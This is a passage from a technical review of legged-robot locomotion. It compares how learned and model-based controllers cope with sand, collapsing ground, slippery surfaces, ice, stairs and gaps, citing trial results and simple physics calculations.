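where k_s is the shear strength of the sand, W the width of the leg and d its depth. If k_s falls to 40%, the leg has to go 1/√0.4 ≈ 1.6 times as deep to resist the same force, and on a slope gravity adds to that force. Until the leg gets there, the robot slides backwards.

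This robot had no learned controller, so the experiment is better evidence of how sand behaves than of when a policy will fail. It does show that a robot can stall on a sand slope without sinking unusually deep. Lifting the feet higher, which is the right response on soft level ground, would do little to prevent the backward slide.

### Uneven support and loose gravel

Sand also makes a foot less able to stop the body from tipping. When a 20 cm sole starts to tip forwards on a hard floor, the centre of support moves almost at once to the toe, 10 cm ahead of the sole's centre. If the sole instead sinks into sand by 1 cm at the heel and 3 cm at the toe, the centre of support moves only 1.7 cm forward, because the supporting force is proportional to depth (F = kAz). For a 35 kg robot standing on one foot, this reduces the resistance to tipping from about 34 N·m to 6 N·m. Quadrupeds have small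 feet and depend little on this resistance, because they balance mainly by spreading weight over several legs.

On gravel, a foot rests on a few stones, any of which may roll. The foot can then slide sideways, turn or drop between the stones without the ground as a whole giving way. Neither F = kAz nor resistive force theory describes this well, because both treat the ground as a continuous material, and a stone as large as the foot is more like a separate, loose object.

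Published trials on gravel have mostly gone well. *Learning fast and agile quadrupedal locomotion over complex terrain* (2022) describes a quadruped that crossed gravel, mud and grass, none of which were in its training. *RAIWAY* (2026) reports on a blind robot with two legs and large wheels, which drove over a bed of loose stones 6 to 8 cm across at a commanded 3.0 m/s. The stones shifted under the wheels, but the robot did not fall. This is weaker evidence for feet than the speed suggests, because a wheel stays on the ground and so avoids the moment when a walking robot puts its weight on a stone it has only just touched.

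### Ground that gives way after bearing a load

Some ground, such as a thin crust over a hole or loose rubble, holds a foot at first and then collapses or shifts. It looks sound on camera, and the robot's first body readings are also consistent with firm ground. In *Memory-Efficient Parallel Policy Learning for Collapse-Reactive Retreat via Hybrid Terrain Modeling*, Kadokawa, Matsunaga and colleagues (2026) trained a blind policy to handle such collapses on the Unitree Go2W, a version of the Go2 with wheels on its legs. The policy drives the robot normally, and when the ground gives way it keeps the robot balanced and backs it out on command.

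Training needs thousands of simulated robots, each with its own collapsing ground. Separate copies of the terrain use too much computer memory, but if the robots share one copy, a hole made by one robot also opens under the others. Kadokawa and colleagues therefore left an opening in the simulated floor and held up each robot's wheels with calculated forces. When a robot triggered a collapse, only that robot lost the supporting forces.

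They simulated three kinds of collapse. In the first, the ground gave way 0.05 to 0.20 seconds after a wheel loaded it. In the second, it sank gradually before giving way, and in the third, it pushed the wheels sideways first. Training on two kinds helped only partly with the remaining one. Policies trained without the sudden collapse survived it in fewer than 10% of typical runs, compared with about 90% for policies trained on all three.

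The comparison methods combined a policy trained on ground that never collapsed with software that detected a collapse and ordered a retreat. In simulation, at speeds of 0.1 to 0.5 m/s, they avoided a fall in fewer than 20% of runs, compared with over 90% for the new policy. The comparison policy had not learned to balance while the ground collapsed beneath a wheel. Slow detection does not explain the difference, because the comparison robots got the order to retreat no later than those using the new policy.

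In the real trials, the team covered or filled a 40 cm wide gap in the floor with a sponge sheet, a rubber sheet, wooden blocks or plastic balls, and tested each method 25 times on each material. The new policy succeeded on average in more than 80% of attempts on the sponge, the rubber and the balls, and less often on the sliding blocks. The simpler comparison method almost never succeeded on the sponge or the rubber.

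Outdoors, the robot also backed away from a ditch and from the edges of walls after one wheel had lost support. This improves on earlier blind controllers, but it depends on low speed and on the other three wheels still having support. The policy had trained only on collapses met while driving forwards. In simulation, it recovered from those in over 85% of runs, but in fewer than 20% when it reversed onto the weak ground.

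The policy sometimes retreated from an ordinary step down as if the ground were collapsing. This happened in up to 10% of simulated runs, most often on descending steps, even though the policy had trained on them. A blind robot gets similar sensor readings at the start of a safe step down and the start of a collapse, so making it quicker to retreat from a collapse risks making it stall on stairs.

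### Getting up on grass and slopes

Soft or sloping ground can also keep a fallen robot from recovering, as the foam did with the Go2 in Yokohama. In *UniReLo*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a blind policy that gets a Unitree G1 to its feet and then resumes walking. Earlier methods mostly rewarded the robot for becoming upright, but on a slope it can do so with its feet badly placed, then slide downhill and fall again.

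The reward in *UniReLo* depends partly on whether the centre of mass lies over the feet, whether the knees are bent suitably for the slope, and whether the robot is slipping. In simulation, the policy stood up and stayed up in 89% of attempts on a 15° slope, compared with 53% for the best earlier method. On flat ground, all the methods succeeded in at least about 90% of attempts, so a test on a laboratory floor would not have shown most of the difference.

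The real robot got up and walked on gravel, on slopes of 10° and 15°, and on grass, which it had not trained on. When Xu and colleagues removed the terrain-related part of the reward, the robot still reached standing height on grass and slopes, but its feet were in unstable positions and it fell again. Height and uprightness are therefore poor signs of recovery, and a count of successful recoveries should also require the robot to walk away.

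### Is wide randomization on rigid ground enough?

The case for simulating only rigid ground rests on robots that have coped with surfaces missing from their simulators, as in the mud and moss trials and when a quadruped crossed unfamiliar gravel. *UniReLo* simulated gravel as a rigid, low-friction surface with bumps of up to 2 cm, yet its policy worked on real stones. Training is also faster with rigid simulation. Luo and colleagues needed about 42 hours to train their policy on a desktop computer, while Lee and colleagues needed about 16 to train their teacher and student.

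Vyas, by contrast, argues that no value of the friction coefficient can reproduce how sand resists a foot. Randomizing friction changes the force at which the foot starts to slide, but sand itself flows, and its resistance depends on the foot's depth, angle and direction. In a simulation of lunar soil, training on granular ground produced a different gait from training on rigid ground, and walking took more energy.

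The trials on real dry sand fit both arguments, because the rigid-ground policy kept up at 1.0 m/s and failed only at higher speeds. At low speed, sand acts enough like uneven or slippery ground for ordinary randomization to cover it. As speed rises, the forces that rigid simulators omit become too large to ignore. Depth probably has a similar effect, although the evidence comes mainly from simulation.

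This comparison doesn't show how well a better policy trained on rigid ground could do. The policy that failed had no network for inferring the terrain from past sensor readings, which had helped the blind ANYmal. Luo and colleagues tested two stronger policies on their real robot, both trained on rigid ground of varied shape. Both could walk at a commanded 1.2 m/s despite training without a soil model, but one used 30% more energy per metre than the policy trained on yielding ground, and the other used 71% more.

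Wide randomization is probably enough for slow inspection work on firm or shallow ground. Controllers that run on beaches or cross deep, loose sand need to be trained with a soil model. Collapsing ground requires separate training, because a model of intact sand doesn't simulate the loss of support.

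## Wet boards, oiled plastic, snow and ice: tests on low friction

On a wet floor or ice, a foot slides across a firm surface, whereas sand makes it slip by giving way beneath it. *Dynamic Locomotion on Slippery Ground* (Jenelten, Hwangbo and colleagues, 2019) describes how this sliding affects a model-based controller on ANYmal. The controller calculated the forces needed to keep the body on its planned path and assumed that each foot on the ground could supply its share. On a slippery surface, low friction can make this impossible. The leg then accelerates along the surface until it no longer supports the body, and the robot collapses.

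The robot's estimate of its own velocity also relied on the assumption that its planted feet would not slip, so a slip made the estimate wrong just when the controller needed it to recover balance.

### Detecting a slip

The remedy was a detector that calculates, 400 times a second, how likely each foot on the ground is to be sliding. It looks mainly at the foot's speed along the ground, v. Even a foot that holds appears to move a little, because the measurements contain noise with a standard deviation of σ. The detector therefore gives a measured speed these two likelihoods:

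P(v | sliding) = 1 − e^(−v²/2σ²)

P(v | holding) = e^(−v²/2σ²).

They are equal when v = σ√(2 ln 2), or about 1.2σ, so a single reading indicates a slip only if the foot seems to move faster than that. A hidden Markov model, a standard method for tracking a condition that sensors cannot observe directly, combines each reading with earlier ones. It also checks for the sudden changes of speed at the start and end of a slip.

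When the detector registers a slip, the motion estimator excludes that foot as if it were in the air. The joints stiffen and pull the foot back towards the place where it lost its grip. The controller also halves the friction coefficient it assumes for that leg, which lowers the sideways force it commands. It restores the old value after half a second of firm contact.

Jenelten and colleagues tested the slip response on a wet whiteboard, where ANYmal trotted on the spot while turning. They ran the test five times with the response and five times without it. The robot still fell when it used the response, but after an average of 69.8 seconds instead of 24.1. Each leg spent 0.88% of the time slipping with the response and 3.20% without it.

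Such detectors rely on an estimate of the body's velocity, which slipping feet distort, and they also react late. In *SlipSense*, Liu, Cheah and Chuah (2026) measured the delay on a Unitree Go1 that trotted at up to 0.3 m/s between a laboratory floor, with a friction coefficient of about 0.8, and a lubricated vinyl sheet, with a coefficient of about 0.1. Motion-capture cameras recorded how far the left front foot slid, and a slide of more than about 15 mm counted as a slip.

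A detector based on foot speed correctly classified 69.3% of about 200 footfalls. Even the 30 smallest slips it caught averaged 81 mm. A foot sliding at 0.3 m/s covers that distance in 0.27 seconds, about two-thirds of the time a foot spends on the ground in each step at the blind ANYmal controller's base rate. A rubber foot with pressure and motion sensors inside it raised the accuracy to 85.9% and reduced the average for the smallest slips to 24 mm, a distance the foot would slide in 0.08 seconds at the same speed. Liu and colleagues have not yet connected this foot to a controller that would use the warning.

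### Four tests of learned controllers

Lee and colleagues repeated the whiteboard test in 2020 with their blind learned controller, which has no separate slip detector. In *RMA*, Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) tested a Unitree A1, a 12 kg quadruped, on an oiled plastic sheet, with its feet wrapped in plastic. In *Concurrent Training of a Control Policy and a State Estimator*, Ji, Mun and colleagues (2022) ran a Mini Cheetah, a small quadruped designed at MIT, across a plate dusted with boric acid powder. In *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot*, Miller, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested Boston Dynamics' Spot on plexiglass plates covered in soapy water, using a policy they had trained at the RAI Institute, a robotics laboratory.

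| Test | Surface | Measured friction | Speed | Trials | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Wet whiteboard | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Learned controller kept walking; model-based one fell |
| Kumar and colleagues | Oil on plastic, feet in plastic | Not reported | Trained for up to 0.35 m/s | Not reported | 90% of runs succeeded |
| Ji and colleagues | Boric acid powder | 0.22 | Up to 3.54 m/s | Repeated until a fall | Built-in model-based controller reached only 1.34 m/s |
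| Miller and colleagues | Soapy plexiglass | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Robot recovered from slips |

Only one of the four groups reported how slippery its surface was, so the results are not enough to rank the controllers. A wet whiteboard may be much more or much less slippery than oiled plastic.

The whiteboard test at least compares two controllers on the same surface. The model-based controller, which built on the work of Jenelten and colleagues, quickly lost its balance, swung its legs violently and fell. The learned controller adapted and kept walking in the commanded direction. The result supports Lee and colleagues' criticism of hand-tuned slip detection, though they report the test only as a demonstration.

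### Rapid Motor Adaptation

Kumar and colleagues named their method Rapid Motor Adaptation. It splits the controller into a base policy that walks and an adaptation module that estimates the conditions. During the first stage of training, the simulator supplies 17 numbers e describing the friction, the load, the strength of each motor and the local ground height. An encoder g compresses them into eight numbers z, and the base policy π chooses joint targets a from these, the robot's current state x and the previous targets:

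z_t = g(e_t)

a_t = π(x_t, a_{t−1}, z_t).

A real robot has no access to e. In the second stage, the adaptation module φ therefore learns to estimate z from the last 50 states and actions, which cover half a second:

ẑ_t = φ(x_{t−50}, …, x_{t−1}, a_{t−50}, …, a_{t−1}).

The estimate only has to lead the base policy to the right action, which seems to be easier than identifying the friction coefficient itself. In simulation, the version that estimated z succeeded in 73.5% of runs, compared with 56.5% for a version that tried to estimate the 17 physical numbers.

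The method resembles the teacher-student training of the blind ANYmal controller, but the base policy stays the same and only the source of z changes. The base policy runs 100 times a second and the adaptation module 10 times, because the A1's computer is too slow to process the whole history at every step.

In one oil trial, the robot began to slip about two seconds into the recording. The slip disturbed its gait, and two of the eight estimated numbers changed in response. The robot then returned to roughly its old stepping rate, with slightly higher torque at the knee. The two numbers did not return to their old values while the robot was on the oil, which suggests that the module detected a lasting change in the ground, not just a single disturbance.

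A success rate of 90% implies at least ten runs, of which roughly one in ten failed. The policy had trained on friction coefficients from 0.05 to 4.5, which includes very slippery ground, but such ground may have been rare. If the simulator drew values evenly from that range, only about 3% of them were below 0.2.

### Running on powder and soap

The Mini Cheetah ran at 3.54 m/s on the boric acid plate, only 6% below its best of 3.75 m/s on ordinary ground, although its training had included no friction coefficient below 0.4. Running at a constant speed needs little net horizontal force, which helps explain the small loss. Stopping needs more, but with a friction coefficient of 0.22, a robot can brake at no more than 2.2 m/s², so it needs at least 2.9 m of the same surface to stop from 3.54 m/s.

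Ji and colleagues trained their policy together with a second network that estimates the body's velocity, the height of each foot and the probability of contact, so the policy was trained on the same imperfect estimates it would receive on the robot. A comparison policy, which was trained on the simulator's exact velocities and used a conventional estimator on the real robot, reached only 2.19 m/s on the powder.

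The policy's advantage seems to have come from learning to tolerate bad velocity estimates rather than from estimating velocity better when the feet slipped. Ji and colleagues recorded the network's and the conventional estimator's velocity estimates on the plate while two of their policies ran, and the conventional estimator had the smaller error in three of the four comparisons. Jenelten and colleagues instead tried to keep slips out of the estimate.

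The robot also climbed a powdered slope of 9.0°. With a friction coefficient of 0.22, the steepest climbable slope is 12.4° (the arctangent of 0.22), so the robot used about 72% of the available friction on average, even though its feet were slipping. On ordinary ground it climbed 19.1°. Policies trained on nearly flat ground could not climb more than 12.4° even with good grip, so a controller's slope limit depends on its training as well as on friction.

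Miller and colleagues give fewer details of their tests on soapy plexiglass, but Spot coped with sudden changes of friction and once stayed upright after a knee hit the ground. Its policy had practised neither in simulation, because the friction coefficient stayed the same throughout each 20-second run, never below 0.3, and a run ended whenever any part of a leg above the foot touched the ground. The policy also receives only the current readings and its own previous action, so it cannot infer friction from a longer history.

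A likely reason is that the simulated robot often received random pushes that changed its speed by up to 0.5 m/s. A slip also changes the body's motion suddenly, so the policy may have responded to slips as it did to pushes. Spot reached the study's best-known speed, 5.2 m/s, on a rubber running track, not on soap.

### Simulation Distillation

All four policies went from the simulator to the slippery surface without further training. In *Simulation Distillation* (March 2026), Levy, Westenbroek and colleagues instead let a Unitree Go2 learn from its own slips. Their study is the most informative of the group because they counted successes and failures at three speeds, before and after the robot adapted.

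Levy and colleagues' method, SimDist, relies on a world model, a network that predicts the outcome of a given series of robot actions. They first trained an expert policy by reinforcement learning in simulation, then recorded about 100 million time steps of simulated walking. In a little over half of these, the expert acted undisturbed. The rest included random errors and actions from earlier, less capable versions of the expert, so that the world model would also learn from mistakes and recoveries.

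The model trained on this data has four parts. An encoder E turns the robot's readings o, which include a map of ground heights, into a list of 64 numbers. A dynamics network predicts how these numbers will change over the next 25 time steps, or half a second, given a proposed series of actions and a summary of the previous half second. Two other networks predict the rewards r̂ during those steps and the long-term value v̂ of the final state.

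On the robot, a planner uses the model to choose actions 50 times a second. It generates several hundred possible series of joint targets and gives each the score

R = Σ γ^i r̂_{t+i} + γ^25 v̂_{t+25},

where the sum runs from i = 0 to 24 and the discount γ is 0.99. The planner averages the series, giving more weight to those with higher scores, and repeats the process several times to refine the plan.

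A plan can only be as good as the predictions behind it. If the simulator made the model expect more grip than the floor provides, the planner will choose steps that slip. To adapt, the robot walks on the real surface, and the training software adjusts the dynamics network to reduce

Σ ‖ẑ_{t+i+1} − E(o_{t+i+1})‖²,

the squared difference between the predicted states ẑ and the states that the encoder derives from the real readings. Everything else stays fixed. Levy and colleagues reason that low friction changes what happens when a foot pushes, but not what counts as good walking. When they let the encoder change too, performance collapsed, because the reward and value networks no longer recognised its output.

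The researchers laid two panels at slopes of 3.0° and 5.7°, covered them with PTFE, the non-stick plastic sold as Teflon, and wrapped the robot's feet in another plastic. They don't give the friction coefficient between the two plastics, but a robot needs at least 0.10, the tangent of 5.7°, to stand on the steeper panel. The coefficients in simulation had ranged from 0.2 to 1.2, and the real one was probably below that range.

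A trial succeeded if the robot covered 1.82 m and cleared both panels. The table gives the number of successes in five trials and the average progress at each commanded speed. The adapted version had learned from 35.7 minutes of walking on the slope. The policy in the last column copied the simulated expert's actions and did no planning.

| Speed | Unadapted SimDist | Adapted SimDist | Policy without planning |
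|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m/s | 0 of 5; 0.70 m | 4 of 5; 1.78 m | 2 of 5; 1.49 m |
| 0.3 m/s | 0 of 5; 0.43 m | 5 of 5; 1.82 m | 1 of 5; 1.43 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0 of 5; 0.90 m | 5 of 5; 1.82 m | 0 of 5; 0.62 m |

The unadapted version failed all 15 trials and the adapted one failed only once, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The improvement came from more accurate predictions. On a recorded walk left out of the training data, the average prediction error fell from 0.076 to 0.019. The model had predicted that the left front foot would stay where it landed, but after adapting it correctly predicted that the foot would slide.

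At the two lower speeds, the unadapted planner did worse than the policy that didn't plan. The comparison is rough, with only five trials per speed, but the planner probably did worse because planning makes a robot more dependent on its model. Unlike the plain policy, a planner searches for the actions that score best, and if the model overestimates grip, those actions may work only on a floor with more friction.

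Levy and colleagues also gave the same slope data to two established methods, RLPD and IQL, which retrain the policy itself. Neither completed a trial, and at every speed both made less progress than the policy they started from. More real data therefore does not guarantee a better controller, because retraining can destroy useful skills learned in simulation. SimDist also worked on 5 cm memory foam, where adaptation raised successes from 5 out of 15 to all 15.

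Levy and colleagues report distance and success but not how often the robot fell, so a failed trial may have ended in a fall, a slide off course or feet that scraped without moving the body. The slope was certainly a triggering condition for failure to progress, and adaptation removed the insufficiency that the slope exposed. Fourteen successes in fifteen trials are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to 28%.

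This kind of adaptation also requires a robot to spend over half an hour on the slippery surface, slipping as it learns. That may suit an inspection robot that regularly walks the same wet floor, but it can't help a robot that meets an unexpected patch of ice and has perhaps one step to react.

### When friction changes under a foot

A robot can settle into a suitable gait on ground that is slippery throughout. But if it loses grip partway through a step, it has already leaned and pushed as it would on dry ground.

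A robot cannot measure the limit of its grip until a foot slides, because the friction coefficient affects the contact forces only during sliding. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) derive this from the contact forces on HOUND, a quadruped from KAIST, in *Online Friction Coefficient Identification for Legged Robots on Slippery Terrain*.

The same property can also keep software that estimates friction from correcting a wrong estimate. If the estimate is far too high, the software's model of the robot predicts that the foot will hold, even while the real foot is sliding. Lowering the estimate slightly doesn't change the prediction, so a method that works in small steps has no basis for lowering it. Kim and colleagues solved this by smoothing the sharp boundary between holding and sliding in the calculation, so that a lower estimate always makes some difference. On the real HOUND, their method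 identified friction faster and more consistently than earlier methods.

After a sudden change, the robot's recent history also becomes partly misleading. If a controller uses the last half second of readings, four-fifths of them still describe the dry floor a tenth of a second after a foot reaches an oily patch. *LLA-MPPI* (2026) examines how the length of this history affects a planner that compares recent motion with the predictions of many simulated models and uses the model that fits best. In a simulated test, friction fell while a robot walked on a slope. The planner chose the wrong friction value because of noise when the history was very short, and because of outdated readings when it was long. An intermediate length gave the smallest error.

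Rapid Motor Adaptation takes between 0.1 and 0.5 seconds to recognize a new surface. Its adaptation module produces a new estimate within 0.1 seconds of the first slip (ten steps of the base policy), but the history it uses still includes data from the old surface until 0.5 seconds have passed (50 policy steps). A robot trotting at ANYmal's base rate puts down a new pair of feet every 0.4 seconds, so recognition would take between a quarter of a footstep and slightly more than one. A small robot such as the A1 may step faster and so take more footsteps during the same delay.

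Recognising a new surface can take too long to prevent a fall. A robot toppling like the one on the wet tiles leans about 1.6 times as far as it did initially after 0.1 seconds, and nine times as far after 0.5 seconds, so it has to begin recovering before it has fully recognised the surface. Spot's recoveries on soap are consistent with this, since its policy received no history and could respond only to how the body was moving.

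Simulated tests by Kumar and colleagues also suggest that recognizing changes faster would help only a little. Friction, load and other conditions changed about once a second on average. The robot succeeded in 73.5% of runs with the adaptation module, and in 76.2% when the simulator immediately gave the policy the true conditions. A policy trained across the same range of conditions without any estimate of them succeeded in 62.4%. Estimating the conditions helped, but most of the remaining failures happened even with perfect information. Slips may account for only some of those failures, because the other conditions also varied and the ground was uneven.

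The edge of a slippery patch is also difficult because one foot may grip while another slides. In a trot, two diagonally opposite feet push together, so if only one grips, its force acts to one side of the centre of mass and turns the body. A uniformly slippery floor weakens both pushes and causes less turning. Two-legged robots have even less support to spare, but in the 2022 study *Adapting Rapid Motor Adaptation for Bipedal Robots*, the biped Cassie kept its gait despite large slips when it stepped onto a wet plastic sheet.

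### Icy regolith and real ice

Patches of ice create such edges outdoors. Mount Hood, a volcano in Oregon, has slopes of loose volcanic soil mixed with ice, which planetary scientists use as a substitute for icy ground on the Moon and Mars. *Legged Autonomous Surface Science In Analogue Environments (LASSIE)* (2026) describes a legged robot that mapped the strength of this ground with a gait called Crawl N' Sense. The ground changed abruptly from bare soil to ice, along irregular lines that followed the shape of the terrain. A robot crossing such a slope could have feet on both surfaces at once.

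Icy ground can break under a robot's foot as well as make it slip. In *Effect of Gait Design on Proprioceptive Sensing of Terrain Properties*, researchers pressed a robotic leg into the soil on Mount Hood. The supporting force dropped suddenly when a thin crust of ice ruptured, while elsewhere the ground yielded gradually.

In *Quadrupedal Legged Locomotion on Icy Regolith*, a 2026 conference abstract, Cho, Liu and colleagues from the University of Southern California describe preliminary field tests with a quadruped. Its feet slipped more on icy snow and sank deeper into softer snow. The robot therefore has to push less hard sideways on icy snow and lift its feet higher in soft snow. Cho and colleagues plan to adapt the gait using measurements of how the ground resists a foot at different speeds, because most existing tests press into snow and ice far more slowly than a robot's foot does.

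The abstract does not specify whether the robot's controller was learned, so it is evidence of how icy ground affects the robot's feet but not of how a learned policy responds. Cho and colleagues also note that few groups have demonstrated legged robots on ice or snow.

The clearest trial on real ice in this literature is still from 2019. Jenelten and colleagues walked ANYmal over uneven, frozen ground, and it recovered after slipping. They used a model-based controller and did not report the number of runs or falls. Learned controllers have crossed snow, as the blind ANYmal did on its hill walks, but the tests on whiteboards, oil, powder, soap and PTFE all used artificial surfaces.

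Those surfaces may also have been less slippery than ice. The only coefficient of friction measured in the learned-controller tests is 0.22, for the boric acid plate. That is more than twice the highest average that Roshan Fekr and colleagues found for ordinary winter boots on wet ice. The difference matters most when a robot has to stop. Regardless of its policy, a robot moving at 1 m/s needs at least 23 cm to stop on the plate, but about 1 m on ice with a coefficient of 0.05.

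## Stairs and edges: tests of step height and foot placement

Dry stairs usually grip well, so a robot's success on them depends more on geometry than it does on ice, where a foot can slip wherever it lands. Each foot has to clear the riser, the vertical face of the step, and land on the tread, the flat part behind it. Heights and distances are easier to set than friction, which may be why researchers have documented their step trials better than their slip tests.

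### Step-height trials on ANYmal

Lee and colleagues drove ANYmal straight at a single step for 10 seconds under their blind controller, ten times at each height. A trial succeeded only if the front and hind legs both crossed. They then repeated the trials with a 10 kg payload, 22.7% of the robot's weight. The robot had never carried a payload in simulation, yet it still crossed steps of up to 13.4 cm, about as high as its front feet rise on flat ground without a load. With the baseline model-based controller, the robot could not cross any step while carrying the payload, and it often fell when it caught a foot on a step.

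Miki and colleagues later tested step heights from 12 to 36.5 cm, again with ten trials each, but allowed only 5 seconds. The blind controller's success rate dropped at 20 cm, where the front legs often got stuck. Even when the front legs got onto the step, the hind legs often failed to follow. The perceptive controller reliably crossed steps of up to 30.5 cm.

Both groups used ANYmal C robots, but their success rates are not directly comparable. A blind robot walking at 0.4 m/s covers only 2 m in 5 seconds, including the approach, and it loses at least one stepping cycle of about 0.8 seconds with each failed swing. A robot that needed several attempts could therefore fail the shorter test and pass the longer one.

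On steps up to 30.5 cm high, most of the perceptive controller's failures were the sidesteps mentioned earlier, in which the robot did not fall but still failed the task. Training had penalised movement across the commanded direction, and on a real staircase a sidestep could take the robot into a wall or over an open side. Miki and colleagues attribute the hesitation above 32 cm to the high penalties that the robot had learned to associate with steps at or beyond its physical limits.

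They also sent both controllers over a course with ramps, 20 cm platforms, 17 cm stairs and a pile of 20 cm blocks. The perceptive controller followed the path without help. The blind one got stuck at three obstacles, and people had to lift and push the robot so it could continue.

### Tripping on the way up, landing hard on the way down

A swinging foot must rise above the edge of a step before reaching it. If the foot hits the riser, it stops while the body keeps moving, and the robot pitches forward unless the leg comes free or another foot takes the load. A blind robot has to hit the step to find it, whereas the perceptive controller lifted its feet in advance.

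Climbing a step is harder for the hind legs. If the front and hind feet are 60 cm apart, a 20 cm step tilts the body by about 19° once the front feet are up, which shifts weight to the hind legs just before they have to leave the ground. Lee and colleagues found that with the front legs on a step, the left hind foot rose 16.6 cm and the right rose 15.9 cm. Both would hit a 20 cm step unless they rose higher.

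At 0.4 m/s, the hind feet in this example reach the step 1.5 seconds after the front feet. The blind controller's two-second history still includes the front foot's collision by then, which helps explain why versions with a shorter history failed so often with the hind legs. The perceptive controller leaned the body forward so the hind legs could swing over the step.

When a robot steps down without detecting the step, its body drops until the leg reaches support, as it does at a hidden edge. A free fall of 18 cm would end at 1.9 m/s. The other legs usually carry part of the weight, but ANYmal still landed hard on its front feet when it descended stairs with its sensors covered.

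A foot can also land on the nosing, the front edge of the tread. Suppose a round foot of radius r comes down with its centre a distance x beyond the edge. The edge then touches the side of the foot instead of its lowest point, and under a vertical load the foot stays put only if

x ≤ rμ / √(1 + μ²).

For a foot with a radius of 3 cm and a friction coefficient of 0.7, the limit is 1.7 cm. With a coefficient of 0.15, as on the wet tiles mentioned earlier, it falls to 0.4 cm. Water or snow therefore shortens the usable part of each tread as well as making it more slippery, although Miki and colleagues' robot managed snow-covered stairs.

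### Simulated stairs with sloping risers

A policy can learn to climb simulated stairs in a way that fails on real ones. Simulators often store terrain as a height map, with one height for each grid point, and join neighbouring points with flat faces. Two points cannot lie directly above each other, so every vertical riser becomes a steep ramp. With points 4 cm apart, a 17 cm riser slopes at 77° instead of 90°.

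These are the slopes that the policy by Miki and colleagues exploited. One likely advantage is that a sloping riser helps to hold the foot up. When a foot pushes horizontally against a face at an angle θ to the floor, the largest vertical load it can carry there, as a multiple of the push, is

tan(arctan μ + 90° − θ).

With a friction coefficient of 0.7, the maximum ratio of vertical support to horizontal push is 0.7 for a vertical riser and 1.1 for one at 77°. For the same push, a simulated foot that runs into the sloped riser can therefore carry almost 60% more weight than a real foot against a vertical one. If a policy relies on this support, training gives it less incentive to lift its feet clear of the edge.

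To fix this, Miki and colleagues built the stairs from boxes, which have vertical sides. Boxes can also form stairs with open gaps or overhanging treads, which a height map cannot represent. They trained on both, as well as on ordinary stairs and stairs with irregular steps. The nominal risers ranged from 1 to 22 cm and the treads from 25 cm to 1 m. More testing in the original simulator would not have exposed the problem, because the test stairs would have had the same sloping risers.

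### Foot length, tread depth and position error

Even a robot that lifts its feet high enough can put them down in the wrong place. How much error it can tolerate depends on the length of its feet. If a foot of length L aims for the middle of a tread of depth T, the whole sole fits only if the error along the tread is smaller than

m = (T − L) / 2.

*DTC* (Jenelten, He and colleagues, 2024) reports that ANYmal's feet landed an average of 2.3 cm from their planned positions on flat ground at speeds from 0.4 to 1.0 m/s. If the errors follow a normal distribution with the same spread in both horizontal directions, the standard deviation σ along the tread is 2.3/√(π/2) ≈ 1.8 cm. The chance that the whole sole fits is erf(m/(σ√2)), where erf is the error function.

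The two-legged Unitree G1 has feet 21 cm long. The table applies ANYmal's accuracy to the G1 on three treads. The last column adds a constant error of 6 cm, which is how far a foot sliding at 0.3 m/s for a fifth of a second can shift a terrain map.

| Tread depth | Margin at each end | Chance that the sole does not fit | Chance with the map shifted by 6 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 cm | 0.5 cm | 79% | Over 99% |
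| 25 cm | 2 cm | 28% | 98% |
| 30 cm | 4.5 cm | 1.4% | 79% |

A sole that sticks out slightly past the edge of the tread can still support the robot, as long as the load stays over the part on the tread. But even a 1.4% chance of poor placement per step adds up to about a 25% chance of at least one poor placement on a 20-step staircase.

Quadrupeds have a much larger margin. A round foot 6 cm across has 11.5 cm to spare at each end of a 29 cm tread, more than six times the standard deviation. Even with the map shifted by 6 cm, the foot would miss about once in 700 steps. On ordinary stairs, a larger map error or a failure to detect the step is therefore a greater danger to a quadruped with this accuracy than imprecise foot placement.

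### Edge landings in repeated trials

Zhang, Seo and colleagues (*RPL*, 2026) tested a G1 under conditions close to those in the example. Their 50 m course had a 20° slope, stairs with 20 cm risers and treads of 22 and 25 cm, and stepping stones 25 cm square with 60 cm gaps. The robot walked the course in both directions, using depth cameras that faced forwards and backwards, and a single misstep ended a run.

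The robot completed six of ten runs, three of the five without a payload and three of the five with a 2 kg payload. Three runs failed when a foot landed too close to an edge, twice on a stepping stone and once at the side of the 1.2 m wide staircase. In the fourth failure, the payload swung on its hook and upset the robot's balance. Zhang and colleagues attribute the edge landings to small amounts of noise or drift, for which the robot's long feet leave little margin.

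None of the four failures involved the front edge of a tread, although the 22 cm treads were shorter than any in training. This is possibly because the training penalised footholds that left part of the sole unsupported. It also penalised contact near the edges of stepping stones, but this evidently did not prevent all such landings. Zhang and colleagues did not use that edge penalty on stairs because a forbidden strip along each edge would have left too little of the tread for a 21 cm foot.

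In simulation, the same method completed ten of ten runs in each direction on a similar course. The result on the real robot was clearly worse, although with only ten runs, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 88%.

Training scores were also poor predictors of which versions would fall. The simulated training stairs were wide, so Zhang and colleagues hid the sides of the depth images at random to prepare the policy for narrower ones. A version without this step completed only two of ten simulated runs forwards and none backwards. Another version, which gave both cameras equal weight regardless of walking direction, completed none of ten runs forwards and two backwards. With this version, the robot fell on the way down the stairs, when its rear camera still showed stepping stones. In training, both versions had copied their teachers' actions about as accurately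 as the full version.

### Gaps and stepping stones

Stepping stones and gaps are hard to learn by trial and error, because a robot that moves at random rarely lands on a usable foothold and earns little reward. DTC, a controller by Jenelten and colleagues, combines a model-based planner with a learned policy. The planner calculates where each foot should land, and in training the policy earns rewards for putting the feet there. On the robot, the policy receives the planned footholds and the terrain heights along the line from each foot to its next foothold.

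Jenelten and colleagues first tested ANYmal without such a planner. They commanded the robot, running the perceptive policy by Miki and colleagues, to cross a 10 cm wide gap at 0.2 m/s. The policy did not avoid the gap. The robot recovered when its front legs stepped in, but its hind legs then fell in and got stuck. It also stumbled along a narrow beam instead of walking on top. The same policy had crossed a mountain without a fall, yet it stalled at a gap far smaller than many trail obstacles.

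With DTC, the robot crossed the 10 cm gap in all ten attempts. It also crossed four consecutive 60 cm gaps in each of four attempts, and a field of stepping stones 20 cm square ten times. It reliably climbed boxes of about 40 cm. With a more detailed planner that took the knees into account, it climbed 48 cm five times, about 50% higher than the policy by Miki and colleagues could climb.

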